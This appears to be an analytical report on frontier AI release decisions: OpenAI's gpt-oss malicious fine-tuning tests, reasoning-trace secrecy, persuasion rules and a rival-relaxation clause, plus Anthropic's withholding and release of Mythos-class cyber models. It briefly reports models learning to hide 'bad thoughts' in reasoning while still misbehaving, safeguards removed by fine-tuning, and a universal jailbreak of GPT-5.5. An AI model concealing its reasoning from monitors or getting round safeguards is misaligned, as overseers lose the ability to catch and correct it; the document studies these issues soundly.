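SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3, and 3 to 5 percentage points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It was good at answering written questions, but worse than experts at working out why an experiment had failed, a task a novice would probably need help with.

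The hacking training achieved little. On professional-level puzzles, the altered model scored 3 percentage points below o3, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). None of the models could break into any of five simulated networks without help. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. That might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but so many failed attempts would probably expose an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning promising approaches, which more hacking training did not fix.

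Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that a real attacker might get more out of the model. Their training sets were small, their software tools were simple, and most of the biology tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones. But they had OpenAI's own training methods, which few attackers could match.

### What the comparison with rivals contributed

Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o3 to assess how dangerous it was in itself, and with DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen to assess its marginal risk. They gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because publishing weights is irreversible. They concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities of open models but would not significantly advance them, and wrote that their findings contributed to the decision to release it.

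OpenAI thus used the comparison with rival models as an additional test. It did not argue that a model with High capability would be acceptable if a competitor had already published one. Wallace and colleagues also warned against relying on marginal risk alone, since small increases in risk can add up.

OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better. In July, while OpenAI was still testing, competitors released Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and OpenAI found in follow-up tests that both were competitive with the altered gpt-oss in biology. The postponement gave OpenAI time to test its model, and the competing releases during that time reduced the marginal risk of releasing it. There is no evidence that OpenAI delayed for that purpose.

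The comparison was slightly unfair to the rival models, because the researchers did not give them the same malicious training and did not let most of them use a browser. An attacker could have made those models more dangerous than they looked in the tests, so the study probably overstated how much danger gpt-oss added. This error would have made OpenAI more reluctant to release the model.

R1 gave OpenAI both a commercial and a safety argument for release, as ChatGPT had done for Anthropic. Customers now had an alternative to OpenAI's closed models, and another open model would add less risk. The timing of the decision is therefore weak evidence of OpenAI's motives. Its testing is better evidence of its sincerity, because the company ran the kind of test it had recommended in March 2024, before DeepSeek was a concern, and published a detailed account that included results in which its model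 was the most capable open one.

### What outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates dangerous capabilities, to review its method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they considered most urgent. It added training data on finding errors in laboratory procedures, which made its simulated attacker stronger. It also created the test on unpublished procedures, whose answers a model could not have found online.

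METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations and judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of the urgent ones. But OpenAI had asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement that let OpenAI review its statement before publication. METR removed a reference to an earlier draft of the study at OpenAI's request, though it said this did not change its conclusions.

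METR's remaining concern was the threshold for High capability. In earlier tests, o3 had outperformed experts on three of four biology evaluations, falling short only at finding errors in published procedures. That test therefore seemed especially important, and METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" but did not disclose them or explain how it had chosen them. Less than three weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had decided to treat ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, so its best systems were already close to the threshold or over it.

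Outsiders could thus examine the measurements but not the standard OpenAI applied to them, so they could not tell which result would have stopped the release. This was still better than with GPT-2, when OpenAI had set no thresholds.

### Hiding and showing the reasoning

When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it described the reasoning trace as a way to "read the mind" of the model and perhaps catch it manipulating users. OpenAI argued that this would work only if the model expressed its thoughts freely, so the company could not train the traces to follow its policies or please users. OpenAI later found that models penalised for "bad thoughts" could learn to hide them and still misbehave.

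OpenAI did not train the traces, so they could contain text that broke its rules, which it did not want users to see. It also cited user experience and "competitive advantage" as reasons for hiding them, and showed users a summary written by the model instead. It admitted that hiding the traces had disadvantages. One was that developers had to pay for reasoning they could not see, which Willison called frustrating in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

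OpenAI's safety argument is a good reason not to train the reasoning traces, and a fair reason not to show them unfiltered to every ChatGPT user. It is a weaker reason to hide them from researchers and professional developers, who could cope with some unpleasant text. Competition better explains that restriction, since a rival with access to the traces could use them to train its own model.

DeepSeek let anyone read R1's reasoning traces. On the day of Altman's Reddit session, OpenAI released o3-mini, which Thurrott said mimicked DeepSeek by showing its thinking. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, said in the session that the company would soon show much more. He had not decided whether to show everything, because competitors could use full traces for distillation, but he knew many users wanted them. On 6 February OpenAI began displaying a more detailed version of o3-mini's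 reasoning. The model first removed unsafe content and simplified complicated ideas, so users still did not see the original traces.

At the time, OpenAI was alleging that DeepSeek might have stolen its intellectual property, according to a TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman*. That suspicion gave OpenAI a reason to reveal less, but it revealed more, which suggests it was responding to users who could now get the same thing elsewhere.

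OpenAI published complete reasoning traces with gpt-oss. It could hardly have hidden them, because anyone who runs a model on their own computer can read everything it generates. But OpenAI also presented showing the traces as good for safety. It had again avoided training them directly, and it hoped developers would monitor them and researchers would study them. In 2024, OpenAI had used the same policy of not training traces directly as a justification for hiding them.

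The two positions are compatible because OpenAI was still concerned about raw traces in 2025. It warned that they could include invented claims and language that did not meet its safety policies, and it told developers to filter or summarise them before showing them to users.

### A commercial motive declared at the start

OpenAI named competitive advantage as a reason when it first hid the traces, so the fuller display of February 2025 does not expose a secret commercial motive. But we can use the display to infer how much each motive mattered, because R1 had changed the commercial considerations and not the safety ones. R1 gave rivals another set of traces to learn from, which made OpenAI's secrecy less valuable, and it gave users a reason to switch. It did not make o3-mini's traces less useful for monitoring or less likely to contain objectionable text.

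Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that OpenAI hid the reasoning traces mainly for competition or mainly for safety. The reader also thinks OpenAI had a 60% chance of showing more of them within three weeks of R1's release if competition was the main reason, and a 20% chance if safety was. Seeing the fuller display then raises the probability that competition was the main reason from 50% to 75%. These figures are invented, and the result concerns only which motive was stronger, so OpenAI may still have been honest in saying it had both.

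OpenAI's filtering of the reasoning traces fits its safety reason better than the timing of their release does. If OpenAI had cared only about keeping up with DeepSeek, it might have shown the raw text, as DeepSeek did. But the filtering is only modest evidence that OpenAI took the safety reason seriously, because it also makes the model harder to distill.

In the o1 announcement, OpenAI listed competitive advantage as a motive but did not say whether it was a minor consideration or the decisive one. Sutskever revealed more about GPT-4 when he said that competition was the main reason for secrecy and that safety would matter more later.

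### What OpenAI published and withheld by late 2026

OpenAI later published the weights of gpt-oss-safeguard, models built on gpt-oss that check whether content complies with a policy the developer supplies. These also come with full reasoning traces. In August 2026 OpenAI was still using gpt-oss-120b to benchmark its own chip, according to its *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*. OpenAI's list of releases from 22 September to 4 November 2026 includes several versions of GPT-6 but no open-weight language model.

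OpenAI now has a much stronger safety reason for withholding the weights of its best models than it had in 2020 or 2024. In September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to reach Critical, the level above High, for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI decided that releasing Astra required stronger safeguards, but anyone with the weights could try to remove those safeguards, as Wallace and colleagues had done with gpt-oss. OpenAI also sells access to Astra, so it would have a reason to keep the weights secret even if the model were harmless.

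Secrecy may protect the public from such a model for only a short time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated in September that open models were about four months behind closed ones. The estimate is for capabilities in general, and open models may be further behind in hacking. OpenAI predicted in its 2024 reply to the government that the most advanced capabilities would eventually spread widely. Like Toner, it recommended using the time before then to strengthen defences.

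OpenAI does not appear to have published the weights of GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, although anyone can download the more capable gpt-oss. Publishing the older weights would now add very little risk, so safety is no longer a convincing explanation for withholding them. OpenAI may want to keep secret what they reveal about its methods, or may see no benefit in preparing obsolete models for release.

OpenAI treats the reasoning traces of its open and closed models differently. When it released GPT-5 two days after gpt-oss, it again gave users summaries of the model's reasoning, and it does not appear to have published raw traces for its leading closed models since. It still has reason to hide them, since raw traces can contain objectionable text and help competitors distil its models, though the gpt-oss licence lets competitors use and modify that model freely.

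## Deep research and safety rules that loosen when a rival releases first

In February 2025, OpenAI published a safety report on deep research, a model that searches the web and writes long reports with sources. The first version suggested that OpenAI was keeping the model from outside developers because of concerns about persuasion. By June, developers could use deep research models. Between February and June, OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a danger that could block a release. It also set out when it might relax its safeguards because a rival had released a dangerous model first.

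### The sentence OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI launched deep research for ChatGPT's Pro subscribers on 2 February. Platformer's *ChatGPT's deep research might be the first good agent* noted that Google had released a product of the same name in December. OpenAI published its safety report, the *Deep Research System Card* (2025), on 25 February. According to the blog post *We're in Deep Research*, OpenAI thought it had to publish safety information before releasing a model to ordinary subscribers or developers, but not before releasing it only to Pro users.

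The original report said that while OpenAI reconsidered its approach to persuasion, it was "only deploying this model in ChatGPT, and not the API". The sentence survives in *Why OpenAI Isn't Releasing Deep Research via API*, All Global News' rewrite of a TechCrunch story. Developers use the API, or application programming interface, to build OpenAI's models into their own software. API access matters for persuasion because a developer's program can send thousands of requests, while someone using ChatGPT normally types them one at a time.

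OpenAI soon retracted the sentence. According to a TechCrunch update, the company said it had worded the report incorrectly and that its persuasion research was separate from its decision about the API. The corrected report no longer connects the two.

If the correction is accurate, OpenAI never claimed that putting deep research in the API was dangerous, and the June release was not a reversal. The correction could have been a way to drop a promise OpenAI did not want to keep, but the mistake was also easy to make, because OpenAI was both reconsidering how it assessed persuasion and keeping the model out of the API. The model needed a lot of computing power, which could explain the delay just as well.

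### What the persuasion tests measured

OpenAI rated deep research Medium for persuasion, on a scale of Low, Medium, High and Critical. Its rules at the time allowed it to release any model that rated Medium or lower with safeguards in place, so the rating did not require it to keep deep research out of the API.

| Test | Task | Deep research's result |
|---|---|---|
| ChangeMyView | Write a reply that might change a Reddit user's stated opinion | 80th to 90th percentile of human replies, like the other models tested |
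| MakeMePay | Play a con artist and talk GPT-4o into handing over some of its $100 | Payment in 36% of conversations |
| MakeMeSay | Get GPT-4o to say a codeword without realising what is going on | 24% success, below GPT-4o itself and far below o3-mini's 62% |

In the first test, human graders scored the persuasiveness of replies from 1 to 5. The model placed in the 80th to 90th percentile, meaning that a random reply from it had an 80–90% chance of beating a random human reply. OpenAI's threshold for far better than humans was the 95th percentile. But the graders judged arguments, and nobody checked whether the people who had posted the opinions would have changed their minds. In the other two tests the victim was another AI model, so the results are poor evidence about how easily deep research could manipulate people.

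OpenAI acknowledged the problem, writing that persuasion in the real world also depends on tailoring content to individuals, distributing it widely and presenting it over time. The influence campaigns it had caught often used repeated exposure or emotional reliance. The Cornell study of GPT-2 had a similar weakness, since it measured whether people believed single articles.

The same report argues that deep research was badly suited to mass persuasion because it was slow and expensive to run, and OpenAI limited how often people could use it. A propagandist would probably prefer something cheaper, faster and less wordy. API access could remove the usage limit but would not make the model fast or cheap. OpenAI had also trained the model to refuse some political persuasion tasks.

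OpenAI was more worried about biology than persuasion. Several tests indicated that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and it expected them to cross that line soon. Yet the withdrawn sentence gave persuasion as the reason for keeping the model out of the API. If OpenAI had been looking for the most convincing safety reason, it would probably have cited biology, which makes a drafting error a little more believable.

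### How persuasion dropped out of the rules

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published on 15 April, sets five criteria for the risks OpenAI tracks most closely. There must be a plausible way for the harm to happen, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability. The harm must also be severe, be something people could not already cause with older tools, and be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

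OpenAI counted harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It kept biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI's ability to improve itself on its list of risks, but concluded that persuasion did not belong there. It would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also argued that many of these risks needed society-wide solutions, and said it was supporting state laws on tracing the origin of AI-made content.

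A definition based on deaths and financial losses suits biological weapons better than propaganda. A foreign government could swing an election without killing anyone or causing a measurable financial loss. OpenAI could reasonably keep its strictest rules for mass casualties, but that is a decision about priorities. OpenAI did not say that models had become less persuasive or society better at resisting them. It said it was still studying models' persuasive abilities, but the framework contains no new test results. In February it had said that its tests missed much of what makes persuasion work in practice, and in April it removed the category instead of replacing the tests.

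The change mattered more for later models than for deep research. The old rules barred OpenAI from releasing a model that still rated High for persuasion after it had added safeguards, but the new rules did not block a release over persuasion, however high the score.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called OpenAI's argument "entirely unpersuasive". He also reported that when he consulted OpenAI's o3 model, it recommended putting the category back. Fortune (2025) observed that a persuasive chatbot is not necessarily dangerous, since Cornell and MIT researchers had found that talking to one could lead people to question conspiracy theories. It also reported that some members of the European Parliament were worried about a similar change in a draft EU code of practice, which made disinformation tests voluntary.

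A year later, in May 2026, OpenAI brought the category back in a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published to meet requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists "harmful manipulation", including influence operations and election interference, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Its threshold for harm is also much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

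OpenAI defined three levels of danger for each of the other categories but none for manipulation, where it called its approach "exploratory". It thought that monitoring a model after release might work better than testing it beforehand. This is reasonable for influence campaigns, which OpenAI has caught by monitoring its own service. But OpenAI can find a campaign this way only after it has begun, and there is still no test result for manipulation that would make it hold a model back.

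### Deep research reaches developers

OpenAI's announcement to developers, *Deep research in the API, webhooks, and web search with o3*, offered them "the same deep research models available in ChatGPT". Developers could now start research tasks from their own programs, using either o3-deep-research or the cheaper o4-mini-deep-research. The Decoder's *OpenAI expands API access to deep research models* also described them as the models ChatGPT was already using. OpenAI had built the February model on an early version of o3, so o3-deep-research was that model or a close successor. It is unclear from the announcement whether OpenAI had updated the model since February.

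Some of the obstacles to mass persuasion had shrunk by then. In April OpenAI greatly increased the number of reports people could request in ChatGPT, to 250 a month for Pro subscribers and 5 for free users, according to OpenAI's *deep research のご紹介* (2025), the Japanese version of its launch page. It did so partly by adding a version that cost less to run. The API then let anyone who could pay automate the work. The larger model cost $10 per million tokens (short pieces of text) it read and $40 per million it wrote, so a propagandist who only wanted large amounts of text still had cheaper options.

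Developers also had a substitute. By the time OpenAI published its safety report in February, Perplexity, an AI search company, had announced a deep research service for developers, built on a customised version of DeepSeek's R1. This gave OpenAI a commercial reason to open its own service to developers and reduced the marginal risk of doing so. OpenAI could have cited either fact in June if it had stood by its original sentence.

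The sentence OpenAI withdrew would also have been a poor release condition. It said OpenAI would keep the model out of the API while it reconsidered its approach to persuasion, and OpenAI ended that reconsideration in April by removing persuasion from the list. The condition depended only on OpenAI's own policy, so the company could have met it without adding a safeguard or learning anything about the danger.

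### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

The April framework also covers what OpenAI may do if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards. The announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), puts it briefly: "we may adjust our requirements." The framework itself sets several conditions:

- OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the other developer has done this.
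- It must judge that relaxing its own safeguards "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It must announce the change publicly.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information that supports this claim.

The clause applies to the safeguards for a dangerous capability, not to the decision about whether a model has it. For biology, OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release in 2025 cannot lower a model's rating from High, though it can lead OpenAI to require weaker safeguards. OpenAI did not need the clause when it published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, because it had judged the model to be below High.

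OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions, and the clause does not require any outsider to agree. An internal group of safety leaders makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Elsewhere, the framework says the safety group also considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it assesses whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI does not say whether it would also announce a decision that a rival's model had changed in this less formal way.

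As far as the public could tell, the clause was still part of OpenAI's rules in the autumn of 2026. The *Frontier Governance Framework* contains no such clause, but when OpenAI (2026) introduced that document, it said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. In August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). On 1 September it still used the 2025 version to rate its model Astra Critical for cybersecurity, although it had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. It is unclear whether the rewritten framework will keep the clause.

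### Reasons to have such a clause

Safeguards block some legitimate requests, as OpenAI's image filters did, and they take money and time to build. If criminals can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model inconvenience honest users and protect hardly anyone. They may also do harm by driving customers to the less careful company. In that case, the public could be better off if OpenAI loosened its safeguards slightly but kept its model safer than the rival's.

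It also helps that OpenAI wrote the rule down in advance. When Google lowered its fairness standard in December 2022, outsiders learned about it months later from a journalist's investigation. A company that follows OpenAI's clause has to tell the public that it is relaxing its safeguards and why. Critics can then check whether the rival's model is comparable and less protected. A reversal under such a rule is weaker evidence of pretext than an unexplained one, because the company named the conditions for it beforehand.

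The alternative to a rule that loosens may be a stricter one that the company breaks. Few businesses will keep losing customers to maintain a precaution they believe has stopped working. If OpenAI had promised never to loosen its rules in response to rivals, it might have abandoned the whole framework under pressure, including the safeguards against dangers that no rival had yet released.

The clause might also discourage other developers from dropping safeguards to win customers, because they would know that OpenAI could follow. A shop's promise to match any competitor's price similarly gives competitors less reason to cut theirs, because they won't keep the advantage for long. But OpenAI has promised to stay more protective, so a developer that dropped its safeguards first would keep part of its advantage. It could also expect less blame once others had loosened their rules too.

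### How small steps add up

Fortune reported that critics of the clause include Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival. The main difficulty is the condition about overall risk. OpenAI writes that a rival's release could raise the "baseline risk" in the world, and it would judge its own change against that higher baseline. If OpenAI then adds a little risk, the next company starts from an even higher baseline.

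A hypothetical example shows how much risk this can add. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack is 1% a year, and four companies take turns releasing models, each releasing two a year. Every new model has slightly better safeguards than the rival model its maker compares it with, but it is also more capable, and on balance it raises the existing risk by a tenth. Each company decides that a tenth is not a meaningful increase.

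| Release | Yearly risk before | Yearly risk after | Increase the company reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00% | 1.10% | One tenth |
| 8th | 1.95% | 2.14% | One tenth |
| 16th | 4.18% | 4.59% | One tenth |
| 24th | 8.95% | 9.85% | One tenth |

After three years the yearly risk is almost ten times as high. Each company has made only six releases, no release has raised the risk by more than a tenth, and every company has met the condition of being more protective than the rival it named. The last release alone adds 0.9 percentage points, nearly as much as the total risk at the start, but its maker can still truthfully report a small increase.

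The result depends heavily on what counts as meaningful, which OpenAI does not define. If each release raised the risk by a fiftieth instead of a tenth, the risk after three years would be only 1.6%. The example also leaves out improvements in defence, which might cancel some or all of the increase. If every model had exactly the same capabilities, the requirement to stay more protective would prevent a downward spiral among companies that obeyed it, because they could weaken their safeguards in response to a careless rival but never below that rival's level. That requirement is the best part of OpenAI's clause, but it gives less protection when capabilities are rising, because better safeguards on a more dangerous model can still leave more risk.

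A fixed baseline would solve part of the problem. If the four companies had agreed to keep the yearly risk below 2%, the eighth release would have broken the limit. OpenAI already compares a model's help with the tools of 2021, and it could use a fixed baseline in the same way when it decides how far to relax its safeguards. But the company due to make the eighth release would object that its release was no more to blame than the previous seven, and without a common rule it would have a strong reason to go ahead. Companies already cite one another's releases in this way. In June 2026, Anthropic cited OpenAI's GPT-5.5 when it released a model it had been withholding.

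OpenAI itself proposed common rules in November 2026. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under the proposal, as summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each of a series of thresholds. The first check would be how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI argued that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors, as it said it had when it recently paused training. If every developer had to meet the same standard, each would know what its rivals were required to do.

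This differs from the 2025 clause, which lets one company loosen its safeguards because another's are weak. But OpenAI has not said where the first threshold would be or what evidence would be needed to pass it. The thresholds would also limit each model's capability individually, so the combined risk from several developers' models could keep rising even if they all stayed within the thresholds.

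## Claude Mythos and Fable: withheld in April 2026, released with safeguards in June

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Anthropic had named a condition for such a release in advance, unlike OpenAI with GPT-2. But seven days before the launch, Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, nobody had yet developed the necessary safeguards.

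### The claim and its condition

Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's skill at hacking to its general ability to understand and change complex software. According to Anthropic's system card, staff began using an early version widely on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. They found that it could discover unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and, without help, write exploits, which are programs or inputs that use a flaw to do something the software should prevent. The same skills help people who repair software, but Anthropic thought they would also help attackers if anyone could use the model.

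Anthropic had much stronger evidence than OpenAI had offered in 2019. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, quotes one of its experiments. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it got 181. Willison also checked Anthropic's claim about a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, and found the recent repair in the project's public records, next to code of about that age.

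In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic wrote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, had not required it to withhold Mythos Preview. It rated the catastrophic risks that the policy covers, such as help with biological weapons, as low. Anthropic could therefore have sold the model without breaking its own rules, and its choice not to is a point in favour of its sincerity. Because the choice was voluntary, no written threshold governed a later release.

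On the day of the announcement, Anthropic said it wanted all its users to have models of this class eventually, but first it needed safeguards that could "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs". It planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model. It seems to have done so, because its May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes a programme that exempted security professionals from cyber safeguards on its public models.

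Anthropic's condition was more specific than Google's for Imagen, which was only "further safeguards", because Anthropic named what the safeguards had to do. Like Google, though, it gave no figure for how reliably they had to work, and it left itself to judge whether they were good enough.

### Who could use Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave access to the model through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations got access. All of them were allowed to use the model only for cybersecurity work.

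Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of its Opus models that spring. It promised up to $100 million in credits towards these costs and $4 million in donations to groups working on open-source security. Credits cost a company less than their face value, but this was still a lot of scarce computing to give away.

On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. The company estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

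The list of partners makes it less likely that Anthropic withheld the model to hide a new product from competitors, since Google and Microsoft, which build models of their own, were given access. But such famous partners would have been very useful for a publicity campaign.

### What the AI Security Institute found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined Mythos Preview independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One is capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden data. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. AISI first reported that Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, and later gave the figure as 68.6%.

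The second kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model must attack from beginning to end. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best.

AISI's range was easier than a real target because nobody was defending the network and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once given access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

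Within weeks, AISI found that a publicly available model did about as well as Mythos. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs and scored 71.4% on the expert tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Its expert-task score differed from Mythos's by less than the margin of error. Schneier (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that anyone could use the OpenAI model.

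The comparison changed when AISI received a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the newer version's results.

| Test | Mythos Preview, first version tested | Mythos Preview, newer version | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert capture-the-flag tasks | 68.6% | Not reported separately | 71.4% |
| The Last Ones (company network) | 3 of 10 runs | 6 of 10 runs | 2 of 10 runs, later given as 3 of 10 |
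| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | No complete run | 3 of 10 runs | No complete run |

Ten runs are too few for a precise comparison. If Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good at The Last Ones, Mythos Preview would still lead by at least 6 to 3 nearly one time in five by luck alone. Mythos Preview's success on Cooling Tower, which no other model had finished, makes luck a less likely explanation.

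Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by a research group, explains much of the confusion. Some early comparisons used a preliminary version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, but Anthropic had given its partners a stronger version. Several benchmarks were also too easy to separate the two models, since both scored near the maximum.

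Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit development. It estimated that the partners' version of Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, so the size of the lead is uncertain, but Epoch had no doubt that Mythos Preview was a big advance in writing exploits.

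Epoch was less sure that Mythos Preview was a leap in finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws at 21 large organisations rose to 262% above their 2025 level in May, but Project Glasswing had also paid for extensive searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, heavily checked software that AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Anthropic had claimed in April that the model was a leap in both skills, but the evidence for finding flaws is mixed, while the evidence for the other skill is good.

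### How long rivals would need

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that "many other AI companies" would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. Anthropic wanted defenders to prepare before that happened. The 6 to 12 months are an estimate of the length of what Toner calls the adaptation buffer.

The first rival caught up sooner than Anthropic had forecast for many companies. GPT-5.5 had matched the preliminary version of Mythos Preview before Anthropic published the forecast, although it was still behind the partners' version. In September, three months after the forecast, OpenAI rated its model Astra Critical for cybersecurity. One company catching up early does not disprove a forecast about many, but it does suggest that even a strict refusal to release Mythos-class models would have kept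 such abilities scarce for months at most.

If Anthropic believed its forecast, it had a reason to withhold the model in the spring, but not for years. It released Fable 5 in June, well before the 6 to 12 months were up, and justified the release by pointing to new safeguards, not the forecast.

### The marketing charge and GPT-5.5-Cyber

Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" over Mythos. Days later, OpenAI restricted its own GPT-5.5-Cyber model to vetted users. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners.

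OpenAI's restriction makes Altman's charge less persuasive but does not refute it, because both companies could have learned that warnings attract attention. The restriction does show that both thought some version of these models was unsuitable for the public. OpenAI sold the ordinary GPT-5.5 with safeguards and kept the more permissive version for defenders, and Anthropic adopted nearly the same arrangement in June. In April and May, then, the companies differed mainly over whether existing safeguards were good enough for a public version.

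AISI's tests support Anthropic on this point. After six hours of work, its researchers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden requests. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided for testing. OpenAI then made several updates, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version.

The Decoder drew a different conclusion from the same tests, suggesting that Anthropic hadn't needed the extra caution, or that critics were right to suspect that a shortage of computing power had slowed the release. The first suggestion is an argument about marginal risk, and it has some force for tasks where the two models performed equally, but much less for exploits, where the version Anthropic was withholding was well ahead.

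Sceptics also noted that no catastrophe had followed the launch of GPT-5.5. That is weak evidence about Mythos Preview if Epoch is right about the difference between the two models. Epoch concluded that if Mythos-level abilities became widely available, developers would probably have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

### Seven days in June

Anthropic commented on its safeguards five times between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the launch of Fable 5.

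| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic wrote about the safeguards | What else it did that day |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | It still had to make progress in developing them | Gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview |
| 22 May | No company had strong enough ones, but it looked forward to a general release "in the near future" | Reported the first results of Project Glasswing |
| 28 May | It was making "swift progress" and expected to serve all customers "in the coming weeks" | Released Claude Opus 4.8 |
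| 2 June | Neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had developed them yet | Announced about 150 new partners |
| 9 June | They were "robust enough for a general release" | Released Fable 5 |

Anthropic had announced the launch when it released Opus 4.8, so it was not a sudden change of plan. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported the plan the same day. The question is how the company could write on a Tuesday that the necessary safeguards did not exist and launch a product that depended on them a week later.

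Anthropic did not mention the earlier statement in its launch announcement. It wrote that it had been improving its safeguards over the past few months. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Dianne Penn, the company's head of product management for research, who attributed the timing to "us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails in place". She did not say why that confidence had grown during the last week.

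Anthropic must have spent more than a week on the safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the company moved staff from other teams in the month before the launch, doubling the number of people working on the problem. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards in the weeks before the launch. So the company almost certainly had a version in testing by 2 June, and its statement that day was accurate only if "develop" meant to finish and approve the safeguards.

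Perhaps the last test results arrived that week. Or perhaps whoever wrote the 2 June post repeated the very similar message of 22 May without asking the team preparing the launch. Either would be innocent, though the second would be careless for a company whose warnings governments were taking seriously.

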